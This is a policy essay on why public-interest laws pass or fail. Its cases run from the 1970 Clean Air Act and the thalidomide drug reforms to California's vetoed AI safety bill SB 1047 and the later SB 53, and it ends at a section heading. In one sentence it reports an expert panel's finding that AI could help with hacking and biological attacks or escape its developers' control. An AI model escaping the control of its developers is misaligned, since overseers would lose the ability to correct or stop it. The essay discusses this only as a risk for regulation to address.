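Public anger has a greater effect when rival politicians both want to benefit from it. In polls reported in *The Nation Tackles Air and Water Pollution* (Layzer and Rinfret, 2019), the share of Americans who named pollution as one of the country's most important domestic problems rose from 1 per cent in May 1969 to 25 per cent two years later. The first Earth Day took place between the two polls, on 22 April 1970. Senator Gaylord Nelson had hired a 25-year-old law student to organise it on a budget of $125,000, and an estimated 20 million people took part.

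Edmund Muskie, a Democratic senator from Maine, chaired the subcommittee on air and water pollution and was likely to run against President Richard Nixon in 1972. Nixon did not want to leave the issue to him, so in February 1970 he proposed national air quality standards and tighter limits on car exhausts. Muskie's own bill, in March, aimed mainly to improve enforcement of a weak 1967 law. In May a study group under Nader published *Vanishing Air*, which blamed Muskie for that law and said he had rediscovered air pollution only when Nixon threatened to take the issue from him.

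The House passed a slightly stronger version of Nixon's bill in June by 374 votes to 1. Over the summer Muskie's subcommittee wrote a much stricter one. It based air quality standards on health alone, regardless of cost or whether the technology to meet them existed, and required a 90 per cent cut in emissions from new cars by 1975. The Senate passed it 73 to 0.

Daniels, Follett and Davis, in *The Making of the Clean Air Act* (2020), call the contest between Nixon and Muskie an "arms race". Nixon had told an adviser not to try to "out-clean" Muskie, because nobody could. He considered vetoing the bill over its car rules, but Legal Planet's *The Clean Air Act Turns Fifty* (2020) says that aides persuaded him to sign it and seek amendments later. He signed it on 31 December, and the White House did not invite Muskie to the ceremony, according to a broadcast reproduced by Bill Downs CBS (2017).

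The legal scholar E. Donald Elliott and his co-authors called this a "politicians' dilemma" in 1985, and argued that the law was stricter than either Nixon or Muskie would have preferred. As long as the public was watching, Muskie had a reason to go further than Nixon's bill, because merely matching it would have given Nixon the credit. Nixon had a reason to accept Muskie's bill, because a veto would have given his rival a campaign issue.

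Another cause, besides competition, was that business was not yet organised to lobby effectively on pollution, as Layzer and Rinfret point out. Later campaigners could not expect that advantage. *A Positive Political Economic Theory of Environmental Federalization* (Johnston, 2014) argues instead that older industrial states were already moving towards regulation, and that national minimum standards stopped less developed states from undercutting them. This may explain some of the support for national rules, but it does not easily explain a unanimous Senate vote, because senators from the less developed states would have had reason to object.

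### A crisis with a bill ready

In *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), the political scientist John Kingdon proposed an explanation for why some crises produce laws and others do not. He described lawmaking as three mostly separate streams. The problem stream contains conditions people want the government to deal with. The policy stream contains proposals that specialists have worked out, often years before anyone wants them. The political stream consists of elections and changes in the public mood and in who holds office. A "policy window" opens when a problem suddenly becomes urgent or power changes hands. A policy entrepreneur must then attach a proposal to the problem before attention moves on.

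Senator Estes Kefauver of Tennessee began investigating drug prices in 1959. In 1961, before there was a crisis, he introduced a bill that would also have given the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) more control over drug research. John Swann, a historian at the FDA, says that drug companies, the doctors' association and even members of Kefauver's own party opposed it. The White House did not support it either.

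Frances Kelsey, a medical officer at the FDA, reviewed an application to sell thalidomide, a sleeping pill that doctors abroad also gave to pregnant women for morning sickness. At that time, according to Smithsonian Magazine, a drug went on sale automatically if the FDA did not act within 60 days. Kelsey held up the application by asking the manufacturer for more evidence of safety. The FDA estimates that the drug deformed more than 10,000 children in the 46 countries that had approved it.

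Kefauver, whose bill was losing momentum, alerted reporters to Kelsey's story, and the *Washington Post* put it on the front page on 15 July 1962. Americans soon learned that the manufacturer had sent more than 2.5 million tablets to over 1,200 doctors for trials on about 20,000 patients. According to Capital & Main, the drug companies argued that more testing would keep useful medicines from patients and that regulation would give the government control over people's lives. The publicity overwhelmed these arguments, and both houses passed a revised bill unanimously on 2 October.

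The FDA drafted some provisions of the 1962 amendments specifically to prevent a second thalidomide, but the best-known provision addressed a different problem. It requires manufacturers to prove that a drug works before they sell it, whereas thalidomide's problem was safety, and Kelsey had kept it off the American market under the old law. The new rule passed because Kefauver was already arguing for stronger drug controls when people became frightened. His original proposals on prices, which would have made companies license their patents to competitors, did not pass; the crisis had given people no new reason to care about them.

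A movement can waste a political opportunity if it has no proposal that a sympathetic legislator could introduce as a bill. Occupy Wall Street attracted enormous attention in 2011, when many Americans were angry about bank bailouts and inequality. *Assessing the Lay of the Land* attributes its failure to the activists' refusal to choose leaders or agree on practical demands.

### Organising new winners

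In that chapter, the political scientist Charles Cameron recommends changing the contest if the present one favours the other side, which he calls "judo politics". Supporters of a bill with organised opponents should find people who would gain from it and organise them, which turns entrepreneurial politics into interest-group politics. He also suggests tactics for each of Wilson's four kinds of politics.

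| Kind of politics | Supporters of the policy | Opponents of the policy |
|---|---|---|
| Client | Supply a public-interest argument, move quickly, avoid attention | Publicise who gains, and organise those who pay |
| Entrepreneurial | Organise the beneficiaries, or settle for a smaller change | Delay until public attention fades |
| Interest-group | Build a coalition, and adjust the proposal to attract new members | Split the coalition, delay, and stress what could go wrong |
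| Majoritarian | Prepare a detailed plan and wait for an event | Usually do little, since change is unlikely |

Coalitions help because they combine groups with different strengths. Companies have money but few votes. Large membership groups have votes but find it expensive to mobilise them. Public-interest groups often have neither, but they may be able to rally people around opinions that most already hold.

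Cameron's most famous example is the Tax Reform Act of 1986. A single tax break is hard to abolish because its benefits are concentrated and its costs are diffuse. Senator Bill Bradley, a Democrat from New Jersey, proposed abolishing dozens of breaks together and using the extra revenue to cut tax rates. President Reagan, who wanted lower rates, took up the idea. The final law cut the top rate of individual income tax from 50 to 28 per cent and the main corporate rate from 46 to 34 per cent.

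Those cuts gave some companies enough at stake to lobby for the bill. Retailers and other companies that used few tax breaks supported it, while property developers and manufacturers that depended on breaks for investment opposed it. The reformers also set the opponents against one another. In the Senate, anyone who wanted to restore a break had to propose another way of raising the money, so a lobby could no longer spread the cost across all taxpayers and had to take the money from a group that would notice. The Senate passed its version in June 1986 by 97 votes to 3.

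Arnold put more weight on procedure. Bob Packwood, the chairman of the Senate Finance Committee, negotiated much of the bill in private, and senators then voted on a large package, so they seldom had to vote openly against a particular industry. The two explanations are compatible, because lower rates gave some companies a reason to support reform and the procedure made it safer for legislators to disappoint the rest. It also helped that the parties were competing for credit and neither wanted the blame for defeating the bill. The case is weaker evidence that a dispersed public can win by itself, since many of the winners were wealthy taxpayers and large companies.

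### Who keeps the campaigners going?

Nader had little money in 1966, and Kefauver could use his Senate staff, but a group that wants to influence a law for decades needs a steadier income. Some of the best-known environmental groups began with patrons, which are foundations, companies or rich individuals that fund a group when its beneficiaries would not. Melnick lists the Ford, Carnegie, Field and Rockefeller Brothers foundations among the early supporters of the Environmental Defense Fund and the Natural Resources Defense Council. As that money declined, some groups relied more on the legal fees they recovered when they won environmental lawsuits. Nader received money from a more unusual source in 1970, when General Motors paid $425,000 to settle his lawsuit over its spying on him. He promised to spend what remained after expenses on monitoring the company.

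In the long run, most of these groups depended on members who gave because they cared about the cause, a motive James Q. Wilson called a "purposive incentive", as distinct from Olson's selective incentives. A member sends a small cheque to help save a forest, for example. Between 1980 and 1990, membership rose from 45,000 to 125,000 at the Environmental Defense Fund and from 180,000 to more than 550,000 at the Sierra Club. Purposive incentives also attract staff who will work for low pay. A Sierra Club employee said of industry lobbyists that "they're mercenaries and we're true believers."

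Melnick argues that groups whose donors give because they believe in the cause are almost bound to exaggerate dangers and demonise opponents, since calm appeals raise less money.

### Are diffuse interests weak in the first place?

Gunnar Trumbull, a political economist at Harvard Business School, disagrees with Olson's followers. In *Strength in Numbers* (2012), he argues that diffuse interests are often well represented, and that the main obstacle in policymaking is establishing legitimacy rather than organising. A company that asks for a favour looks selfish, so it needs to connect its request to a wider benefit. Consumers have little organisation, but politicians readily accept that their interests matter. Trumbull describes "legitimacy coalitions" in which activists, officials and firms unite around a public purpose, such as protection from harm or wider access to goods. His cases, from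 several countries, include retailing, consumer credit, farming and medicines.

The American cases partly support Trumbull. FDA officials helped to write the 1962 amendments, and Melnick says the Environmental Protection Agency was central to creating the Superfund programme. Officials have salaries, expertise and a professional interest in the work, so they do not face the collective action problem that consumers do. Firms can also help, but they want something in return. In 1990, for instance, ethanol and methanol producers joined environmentalists in demanding cleaner fuels, and wanted the rules to favour their products. Trumbull's cases show that coalitions of this kind can win in very different countries and industries. But he selected the cases, so they cannot show how often dispersed interests go unrepresented because no official or firm finds it useful to support them.

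### How industries respond, and a campaign that failed

Besides delaying, an industry can try to make change look more frightening than the existing problem. It only has to convince one person with the power to block a bill. In 1970 the carmakers' association told Muskie's subcommittee that manufacturers would have to shut down if the clean air bill passed, according to testimony collected in the Cry Wolf Project's *Clean Air Act of 1970*.

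Stories of successful campaigns can make winning look easier than it is. Environmental groups had more members in the 1980s than in 1970, but they spent most of the decade failing to strengthen the Clean Air Act. Nearly every Congress considered amendments, but none passed until 1990. The main new issue was acid rain, which comes largely from coal-burning power stations. Public support was strong, and by 1989 about 70 per cent of Americans agreed that environmental standards "cannot be too high" and that improvements must continue regardless of cost.

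Opponents of acid rain controls used delay and fear effectively. The Reagan administration said it needed more research before imposing controls, and a ten-year federal study gave it a reason to wait. Electricity companies in the Midwest warned of higher bills, and coal miners feared for their jobs, so the costs no longer seemed to fall only on rich companies. Opponents also held posts in Congress from which they could block bills. John Dingell, a Democrat who defended Detroit's carmakers, chaired the House committee responsible for clean air. Robert Byrd of West Virginia, a coal state, led the Senate's Democratic majority in 1987 and 1988 and kept acid rain bills off the floor.

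The campaign succeeded after a new president and a new Senate majority leader took office. George Bush, who had promised in the 1988 election to be the "Environmental President", proposed an acid rain programme in 1989. George Mitchell of Maine, who had long wanted acid rain controls, replaced Byrd as majority leader. Democrats in Congress then made Bush's proposal stricter, much as Muskie had done with Nixon's. Bush threatened a veto but signed the law in 1990.

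### Conditions for a victory

The following conditions come from a handful of well-known cases, mostly victories, so they can help assess a campaign but can't reliably predict whether it will win. Studies that sample ordinary lobbying campaigns give a better idea of the odds of winning. A campaign may meet each condition fully, partly or not at all, and that judgment should rest on evidence from before the final vote.

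1. A campaigner has enough money and press attention to tell voters how their own legislators voted.
2. A legislator or official with real power over the bill treats it as a priority and stands to gain from its success.
3. At least two rival politicians or parties want credit for acting, or fear blame for blocking the bill.
4. A recent event has made the harm vivid, and supporters had a workable proposal before it happened.
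5. At least one organised group with its own stake, such as a company, a union or a government agency, works for the bill.
6. Most voters who hear about the bill believe that the industry will pay for it, not they themselves.
7. No determined opponent controls a veto point, or the person who does would pay a political price for using it.

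## Why did California's SB 1047 pass the legislature and then get vetoed?

Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047 in February 2024 to reduce the risk that very powerful AI models would cause catastrophes. California's legislature passed the bill by wide margins, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it a month later, on 29 September. Wiener's campaign for the bill was what Wilson calls entrepreneurial politics.

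### What the bill required

The final text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), would have covered only models whose training used more than 10^26 arithmetic operations and cost more than $100 million in computing power. A company that fine-tuned (further trained) someone else's covered model would have counted as a developer only if it used at least 3 × 10^25 operations and spent more than $10 million on them. From 2027 a state agency could have changed the operation thresholds, but only the legislature could have changed the dollar thresholds, apart from automatic increases for inflation. When the bill reached the Assembly in June, staff of the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection wrote in *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024) that models this advanced were "not yet known to exist".

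The bill was meant to prevent "critical harms". These included mass casualties from chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. They also included harm on that scale from a model acting with little human supervision, if the same conduct would be a crime for a person. The bill excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere.

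| When | What a developer had to do |
|---|---|
| Before training | Protect the model against theft and misuse; be able to shut down every copy under its control; write a safety and security protocol, follow it and publish a redacted version |
| Before release | Assess whether the model could cause or materially enable a critical harm; record the tests in enough detail for others to repeat them; take reasonable care to add safeguards; withhold the model if an unreasonable risk remained |
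| Every year | Hire an outside auditor, from 2026; send the attorney general a statement of compliance signed by a senior executive |
| After a safety incident | Report it to the attorney general within 72 hours |

The attorney general could have sued developers who broke these rules. For a violation that caused death, injury or damage, or an imminent threat to public safety, the maximum fine would have been 10 per cent of the cost of the computing power used in training, and 30 per cent for later violations. For a model trained with $100 million of computing power, those fines would have been $10 million and $30 million. The bill would also have protected employees who reported dangers to the state and required operators of large computing clusters to check their customers' identities. It included plans for CalCompute, a public computing cluster for researchers and start-ups.

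Much of the argument was about the words "reasonable care". In *A Heated California Debate Offers Lessons for AI Safety Governance*, Kohler and Klaus (2024) point out that negligence law already requires AI developers to take reasonable care that their products do not harm others. They think the bill mainly spelled out what this duty meant for the largest models. But it would also have let the state act against a company that refused to test its models, without waiting for victims to sue.

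### How the sponsors built support

Wiener got the idea from "AI salons" in San Francisco, where researchers, entrepreneurs and activists discussed the future of AI, according to a *New York Times* report quoted by Astral Codex Ten. That blog supported the bill and interviewed anonymous people who had worked for it, so it is useful on how the coalition formed but less reliable on the motives of the bill's opponents.

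Outside groups in California can formally sponsor a bill, which usually means helping to write it and campaign for it. SB 1047 had three sponsors. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund is linked to a research organisation led by Dan Hendrycks, who gave up about $20 million of shares in an AI company after opponents accused him of a conflict of interest. Encode Justice is a youth movement founded by teenagers. Economic Security California Action, a progressive group, wanted CalCompute and had no particular interest in catastrophes. Astral Codex Ten suggests that someone made a deal to combine CalCompute with the safety rules. Including CalCompute gave university researchers something concrete to gain, much as Cameron recommends for entrepreneurial politics.

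The scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, whose work on neural networks underlies modern AI, supported the bill, as did some people in the industry. On 9 September, at least 113 current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta and xAI wrote to Newsom in its favour, according to Wikipedia's article on the bill. Elon Musk, who runs xAI, said California should pass it. His endorsement was especially useful because opponents were portraying the bill as an attack on progress by Democrats who liked bureaucracy, and Musk did not easily fit that description.

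The actors' union SAG-AFTRA had different worries. Its letter to Newsom suggested that it mainly feared AI would copy its members' voices and take their jobs, which SB 1047 would have done little to prevent. Encode Justice recruited more than a hundred of the union's members to the campaign. Dean Ball complained that some of them dismissed the idea of catastrophic risk and simply disliked AI. The union brought fame and political influence, but Newsom could please it without signing SB 1047. Twelve days before the veto, he signed two bills against unauthorised digital copies of performers.

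### The arguments against the bill

Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024) reports that Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed the bill. So did the trade associations TechNet, Chamber of Progress and the California Chamber of Commerce. Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm with many AI investments, ran the most aggressive public campaign against it. Some opponents repeated the charge that safety rules protect large companies from small ones, but they had better arguments than this one.

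One objection to SB 1047 concerned open models, which anyone can download, alter and run. A developer cannot supervise or recall copies on other people's computers, yet under the bill it kept some responsibility for an altered copy unless whoever altered it had spent more than $10 million doing so. A company facing that responsibility might stop releasing its models. IAPP's *California awaits fate of legislature-approved AI safety bill* reports that Mozilla, Hugging Face and EleutherAI, which all promote open AI, told Wiener that the bill's definitions were vague and that its thresholds would soon be obsolete. Supporters replied that a developer would be liable only if its own model had materially contributed to the harm. That limit protects the developer of a harmless model, but the objection was still serious, because the only adequate precaution for a model that could help someone build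 a weapon might be never to release it openly.

CalChamber argued that when someone misuses a model, "liability should rest with the user who intended to do harm", because a developer cannot foresee every use. Platformer's *California's controversial AI bill is on the verge of becoming law* treats who should be liable for misuse as the central question in the debate. The argument for also holding the developer liable is that a terrorist will not obey California's rules and cannot compensate thousands of victims, whereas the developer can test the model beforehand. The bill required developers to take reasonable care, not to foresee every use.

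A third complaint was that the bill judged models by their size and cost, not by what people used them for. A small model that helps run a power station may be more dangerous than a huge one that writes advertisements. Supporters answered that the catastrophes they feared would come from general abilities, such as knowledge of biology, which a large model has whatever its customers do with it. Training cost is at best a rough measure of such abilities. The bill's drafters chose it partly to reassure start-ups that the rules would not apply to them.

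OpenAI, CalChamber and several members of Congress also wanted the federal government to set the rules. CalChamber warned legislators of "an increasingly fragmenting AI regulatory framework" in its *Floor Alert* (2024). Wiener agreed that Congress would ideally set the rules, but it had not done so. KQED's *California Blinks* (2024) notes that the House science committee had recently approved nine AI bills, but that no committee had passed anything with the scope of SB 1047.

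Other claims were false or out of date. The start-up investor Y Combinator said developers could go to jail for failing to anticipate misuse, which Wiener called "categorically false". Early versions did make developers certify their compliance under penalty of perjury, but a developer would have had to lie to the state to commit perjury, so failing to predict misuse would not have counted. Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist at Stanford, wrote in *Fortune* that the bill's "kill switch" would devastate open-source AI. By then, the Assembly's privacy committee had narrowed the shutdown requirement to exclude altered copies outside the developer's control.

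Li's article mattered because politicians relied on it. Nancy Pelosi, the former Speaker of the US House, called the bill "ill informed" and cited Li as California's leading AI academic. Neither Pelosi nor Li mentioned that Li had founded a billion-dollar AI start-up with money from Andreessen Horowitz. Supporters suspected that Pelosi also wanted to weaken Wiener because he might run against her daughter for Pelosi's seat in Congress, but Astral Codex Ten offers this only as speculation. Pelosi represented San Francisco and had many friends and donors who invested in technology, and those ties alone may explain her opposition.

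### What changed in August

Wiener amended the bill ten times between March and August. Only some of the changes favoured industry. CalChamber had complained in the spring that developers could avoid most duties only by showing that a model was safe before training it, which was impossible. The privacy committee's staff agreed that the exemption made little sense and removed it, so every covered developer now had to assess its risks. The committee also required outside audits.

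The August amendments mostly went in the opposite direction. The Assembly Appropriations Committee added them on 15 August, and Nathan Calvin, who worked for one of the sponsors, listed them in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*. He seldom named who had asked for each change, so the table's last column draws partly on other accounts of the negotiations.

| Before | After | Source of the pressure |
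|---|---|---|
| The attorney general could seek fines before any harm had occurred | Fines only for violations that caused harm or an imminent threat | Anthropic |
| A new Frontier Model Division would oversee developers | No division; an existing agency took over its main tasks under a board of nine | Critics of the cost of a new agency |
| Developers certified compliance under penalty of perjury | Signed statements, with no new criminal liability | Opponents in the start-up world |
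| Developers had to give "reasonable assurance" against critical harm | Developers had to take "reasonable care" | Developers who said nobody could give such an assurance |
| Computing power alone decided who was responsible for a fine-tuned model | A cost of more than $10 million was also necessary | Open-source developers |
| Developers and cloud companies had to publish uniform prices | No such duty | Start-ups and larger companies |
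| Safety protocols and audits went to the state | Developers also had to publish them, with redactions | The loss of the division that would have received them |

Zeff (2024), in *California weakens bill to prevent AI disasters before final vote*, reports that Wiener thought he had now addressed the core concerns of Anthropic and many others. Anthropic had declined to support earlier versions. On 21 August its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote to Newsom that the bill's "benefits likely outweigh its costs", as quoted in The Verge's report of the Assembly vote. Amodei did not fully endorse the bill, because he still found parts of it worrying or ambiguous, but his letter showed that at least one leading developer thought it could accept the law.

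Google, Meta and OpenAI still opposed the bill. CalChamber told legislators that "no amount of fine-tuning or clarification" could repair it. Wiener had weakened the rules, as Peltzman's model would predict, but most of the industry kept fighting the bill. Gary Marcus, a scientist who often criticises AI companies, told KQED that the bill was by then mainly symbolic. That seems too harsh, because it still included the audits, the fines and the ban on releasing unreasonably dangerous models.

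### Why the industry did not stop it in the legislature

SB 1047 never came close to dying in committee, even though it threatened some of the richest companies in the world. The votes below are from the official history reproduced in FastDemocracy's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*.

| Date in 2024 | Stage | Yes | No |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 April | Senate Judiciary Committee | 9 | 0 |
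| 23 April | Senate Governmental Organization Committee | 11 | 0 |
| 16 May | Senate Appropriations Committee | 5 | 0 |
| 21 May | Full Senate | 32 | 1 |
| 18 June | Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee | 8 | 0 |
| 2 July | Assembly Judiciary Committee | 9 | 1 |
| 15 August | Assembly Appropriations Committee | 11 | 3 |
| 28 August | Full Assembly | 48 | 16 |
| 29 August | Senate, agreeing to the Assembly's changes | 30 | 9 |

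The California State Assembly's *Assembly Journal* (2024), the official record, lists 48 members in favour and 16 against in the final Assembly vote. Many accounts give that vote as 49 to 15 and the final Senate vote as 29 to 9. Those figures appear in press releases from Wiener's office, which probably went out before members had finished adding or changing their votes.

The unanimous committee votes overstate how much legislators agreed. In California a bill needs a majority of all members, so not voting has the same effect as voting no. None of the three Republicans on the privacy committee voted on the bill in June, according to Open States' *Vote on SB 1047* (2024), and 15 members of the full Assembly did not vote in August. Opposition also grew as the bill became weaker. Only one senator voted against the stricter version in May, and nine voted against the milder one in August. Jacqui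 Irwin, a Democrat, supported the bill in the privacy committee and opposed it on the Assembly floor. The industry's campaign was evidently having some effect, though it had begun with little support in the legislature.

Timing partly explains why the bill passed the legislature. It cleared three Senate committees before most of the public argument began. It regulated models that nobody had built yet, so start-ups and investors may have been slow to see it as a threat. The committee staff who examined it closely also sided with its author, Senator Scott Wiener. They told the privacy committee that the requirements were "not onerous" and the least Californians should expect of the companies.

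Wiener's willingness to bargain also helped him. He met with Andreessen Horowitz, the large technology companies and Stanford professors who opposed the bill, and he could tell colleagues in August that he had answered the reasonable objections. Legislators did not face a united industry, because Anthropic and Musk were partly or wholly on his side. The appropriations committees in both chambers temporarily held the bill back. The Assembly committee then amended it, so the companies won concessions at a stage where they might have hoped the bill would fail without a public fight.

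The companies may also have had less need to win in committee than the theory of veto points suggests. They knew the bill would reach Newsom, and persuading one governor is easier than persuading half of a legislature. Legislators also knew he would have the final decision, so some could vote for AI safety and leave him to take responsibility for the economic effects, although nobody has shown how many reasoned this way.

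### What Californians told the pollsters

Both sides claimed that the public agreed with them. In July the Artificial Intelligence Policy Institute, which favours regulation, described SB 1047 to Californians as a law that would require safety tests and make developers liable for catastrophic harm if they had not taken appropriate precautions. It found 59 per cent in favour and 20 per cent against, and its two polls in August also found majorities in favour. A poll for CalChamber found 28 per cent in favour and 46 per cent against. Its pollsters told people that the bill would create a new state agency, that small start-ups might be fined tens of millions of dollars for not carrying out orders from "state bureaucrats", and that companies might leave California and take jobs with them.

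Few respondents can have known more about the bill than the question told them. The Institute mentioned the bill's protection but not its costs, while CalChamber mentioned the costs without the protection and did not explain that the main rules applied only if a company spent $100 million on training a model. A well-funded start-up could spend that much, but the small companies most people would imagine could not. In effect, the two polls tested the rival campaigns' messages. As Wilson would expect, many people turned against the bill once they believed small businesses and workers would pay for it.

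Supporters then worked with critics to write a question both considered fair. According to Astral Codex Ten, Californians favoured the bill by 62 per cent to 25, with strong support among Democrats, Republicans and technology workers. This is the best of the three figures because neither side wrote the question alone. Still, respondents chose a side after hearing only a short description, and Newsom had little reason to think that many of them would remember his decision at an election.

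### The veto message

The legislature sent Newsom the bill on 9 September, and he vetoed it a day before the deadline. In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) accepted much of the supporters' case. He agreed with Wiener that California "cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe" before acting, and called for safety protocols with clear and severe consequences for bad actors. But he objected that covering only the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", since smaller, specialised models might turn out to be as dangerous or more so. He also objected that the bill did not take into account whether a system was used in a high-risk setting, made critical decisions or used sensitive data. He added that any rules should be based on evidence about what AI systems can do.

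His message is more interesting when set beside the arguments that opponents had made.

| Opponents' argument | Newsom's response |
|---|---|
| The dangers are imaginary | Rejected: he disagreed with people who saw "no problem here to solve" |
| Washington should regulate AI, not the states | Rejected: rules for California alone "may well be warranted" |
| The thresholds depend on size and not on use | Accepted: this became his main reason |
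| The bill would hurt open models | Not mentioned |
| Developers should not answer for other people's misuse | Not mentioned |

Astral Codex Ten finds Governor Newsom's main reason for the veto, that the bill covered too few models, hard to believe because nobody had opposed the bill on those grounds. Opponents had wanted a guarantee that small models would stay exempt. The claim that nobody raised the objection is slightly overstated, since critics of thresholds based on computing power did want the state to look at risk and use instead. The bill also had a real gap, because the state agency could have lowered the number of operations that made a model subject to the rules, but not the $100 million cost threshold. A cheap but dangerous model would therefore have stayed exempt until the legislature acted.

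The bill's omission of small models is still a weak reason for a veto. If large models and some small ones are dangerous, regulating only the large ones leaves the public safer than regulating none. Newsom argued that people might relax too soon, but he gave no evidence that they would. He also complained that the bill imposed strict standards on "even the most basic functions" if a large system performed them. But a model used mostly for basic tasks can also help someone attack a power grid, and the bill's duties addressed that risk.

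### Why did Newsom veto it?

Supporters mostly blamed the veto on pressure from rich opponents. Transformer's *Gavin Newsom has caved to the billionaires*, an opinion piece, says that Andreessen Horowitz hired Jason Kinney, a lobbyist close to Newsom. It adds that Ron Conway, a major Democratic donor with stakes in OpenAI, Anthropic and the French company Mistral, reportedly lobbied hard against the bill. Newsom had reason to be grateful to Conway, who helped organise the technology industry against the 2021 attempt to recall the governor and gave $200,000 himself. Such connections are most useful when one person makes the decision, as with a governor's veto.

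These facts show that opponents had access to Newsom, but not what they told him or whether it changed his mind. Supporters had access too. KQED reports that insiders on both sides lobbied his office heavily during September, as did members of Congress and Hollywood celebrities. Companies must tell the state how much they spend on lobbying and which bills they lobbied on, but not how much they spent on each bill, so their filings don't show how much they spent opposing SB 1047.

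Newsom may not have needed lobbying to veto SB 1047, since any governor knows that California depends on technology companies for jobs and on wealthy investors and employees for income tax. Political scientists call this influence structural power. Newsom began his veto message by noting that the state was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies. In another veto message that year, reprinted in the California State Senate's *Senate Supplemental File* (2024), he complained of a $44.9 billion budget shortfall. CalChamber's *AI Models Bill Will Hurt Economy/Industry, Study Concludes* (2024) had publicised a study predicting that much of the state's AI industry would close or leave if SB 1047 became law.

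The threat to leave California was weaker than it sounded, because the bill defined developers by the models they trained, not by where their offices were. A company that moved to Texas but kept selling to Californians would have had trouble escaping the rules. But Newsom could not be sure how companies would react. Thad Kousser, a political scientist at the University of California, San Diego, told KQED that many people in Sacramento lacked the technical knowledge to predict the bill's effects, and that with so many industry voices calling it dangerous, "maybe the safer step is just vetoing".

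California's dependence on the AI industry fits the different decisions of the legislature and the governor better than lobbying alone does. Each of 120 legislators bears a small part of the blame if an industry declines, while a governor bears most of it, especially one widely expected to run for president. But this dependence did not make Newsom refuse all regulation. He signed 17 bills on generative AI in 2024 and, in 2025, SB 53, Wiener's narrower law on frontier developers.

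SB 53 is also the best evidence that Newsom's objections to SB 1047's design were partly sincere, because a governor who only wanted to protect the companies could have vetoed SB 53 too. In mid-September 2024, before he announced his decision on SB 1047, Newsom said publicly that he worried about a chilling effect, particularly on open-source AI. Oddly, his veto message omits this concern, which was among the strongest arguments against the bill. He may have thought a promise of broader regulation would be easier to defend than a favour to developers.

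Wiener's account of the negotiations suggests that Newsom's objections were not purely technical. He told KQED that the governor's office did not engage with Wiener's office while the bill was moving through the legislature. If the thresholds were Newsom's main problem, his staff could have asked for different ones in June or July, when Wiener was accepting amendments from almost everyone else. Governors often avoid bargaining over unfinished bills, so the silence does not prove bad faith, but it suggests that no one on Newsom's side was trying very hard to save the bill.

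On the day of the veto, Newsom announced that a group of experts would advise the state on AI rules, and he named Li first. The bill's supporters saw this as a reward for an opponent with a financial interest. The choice is equally consistent with Newsom agreeing with Li about the bill and wanting a version that the industry could accept.

The most plausible explanation is that Newsom vetoed the bill because California depends on the industry and he had real doubts about the bill's design. He could not judge the economic risk and expected to be blamed if the industry turned out to be right. The lobbying probably made that risk look larger, but how much larger is unknown, and he might have vetoed the bill even without Conway's or Kinney's involvement.

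Newsom also had little reason to fear that a veto would provoke what Arnold called the inattentive public. SB 1047 had capable campaigners and a popular cause, but no AI disaster had yet frightened voters, and no rival of Newsom's was competing with him for the credit. He had to weigh the distant possibility that a catastrophe after a veto could ruin his reputation against the immediate anger of donors and companies if he signed.

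The legislature had no realistic chance of overriding the veto. An override required 27 votes in the Senate, where 30 members had supported the final version, and 54 in the Assembly, where only 48 had. Wiener would have needed six more Assembly members to oppose the governor, and most members belonged to the party he led.

Supporters disagreed about what to try next. Some wanted to ally with unions, actors and campaigners against disinformation behind a much broader bill, arguing that the companies had rejected the mildest law they would ever be offered. Ball urged them to break SB 1047 into smaller pieces, such as audits, transparency rules and whistleblower protection. Whistleblower protection had attracted little opposition, and LAist found that Meta, Microsoft and Google had barely mentioned it in their long letters against the bill. Wiener's next bill was closer to what Ball had advised.

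## Why did SB 53 in California and the RAISE Act in New York become law?

On 29 September 2025, a year after vetoing SB 1047, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed SB 53, a narrower bill by the same senator, Scott Wiener. New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the RAISE Act in December, only after its sponsors agreed to replace most of it with California's wording. Both laws require developers of the most powerful AI models to publish their plans for preventing catastrophes and to report serious incidents. Neither law includes the ban, found in SB 1047 and the original RAISE Act, on releasing a model that poses an unreasonable risk.

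### The governor's experts

On the day he vetoed SB 1047, Newsom asked three people to advise the state, according to the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models' *Update from the Co-Leads of the Joint California Policy Working Group* (2024). They were Fei-Fei Li, whose criticism of the bill had influenced other politicians; Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former judge and head of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace; and Jennifer Tour Chayes, a dean at the University of California, Berkeley.

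The group published a draft in March 2025 and its final report on 17 June. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) endorsed no particular bill. It recommended a "trust but verify" approach, under which companies would disclose how they assess and reduce the risks of their models, along with the results of their pre-release tests. Developers would have to report accidents, and users could do so voluntarily. The group also suggested protecting employees who report conduct that is dangerous but breaks no existing law. It found "growing evidence" that AI could help with hacking and biological attacks or escape its developers' control.

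Wiener introduced SB 53 in January without waiting for the experts' report. By the end of May the Senate had voted 37 to 0 for a version that mainly protected whistleblowers and planned for CalCompute, the public computing cluster. Those were among the least disputed parts of SB 1047. The California Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 53* (2025) records that the safety rules were added later, in the Assembly, so the unanimous vote is poor evidence that senators wanted them. But when the experts reported, Wiener already had a bill halfway through the legislature. Having a bill ready in this way fits John Kingdon's account of why some crises produce laws.

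The bill's supporters then tied it closely to the report. In a letter to legislators, one of the sponsors and its allies matched the report's recommendations to parts of the bill. The statute's findings also refer to "the Governor's California Report on Frontier AI Policy". A second veto would have been awkward for Newsom, because he would have had to reject advice he had commissioned from a panel led partly by a critic of the earlier bill.

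### What SB 53 requires

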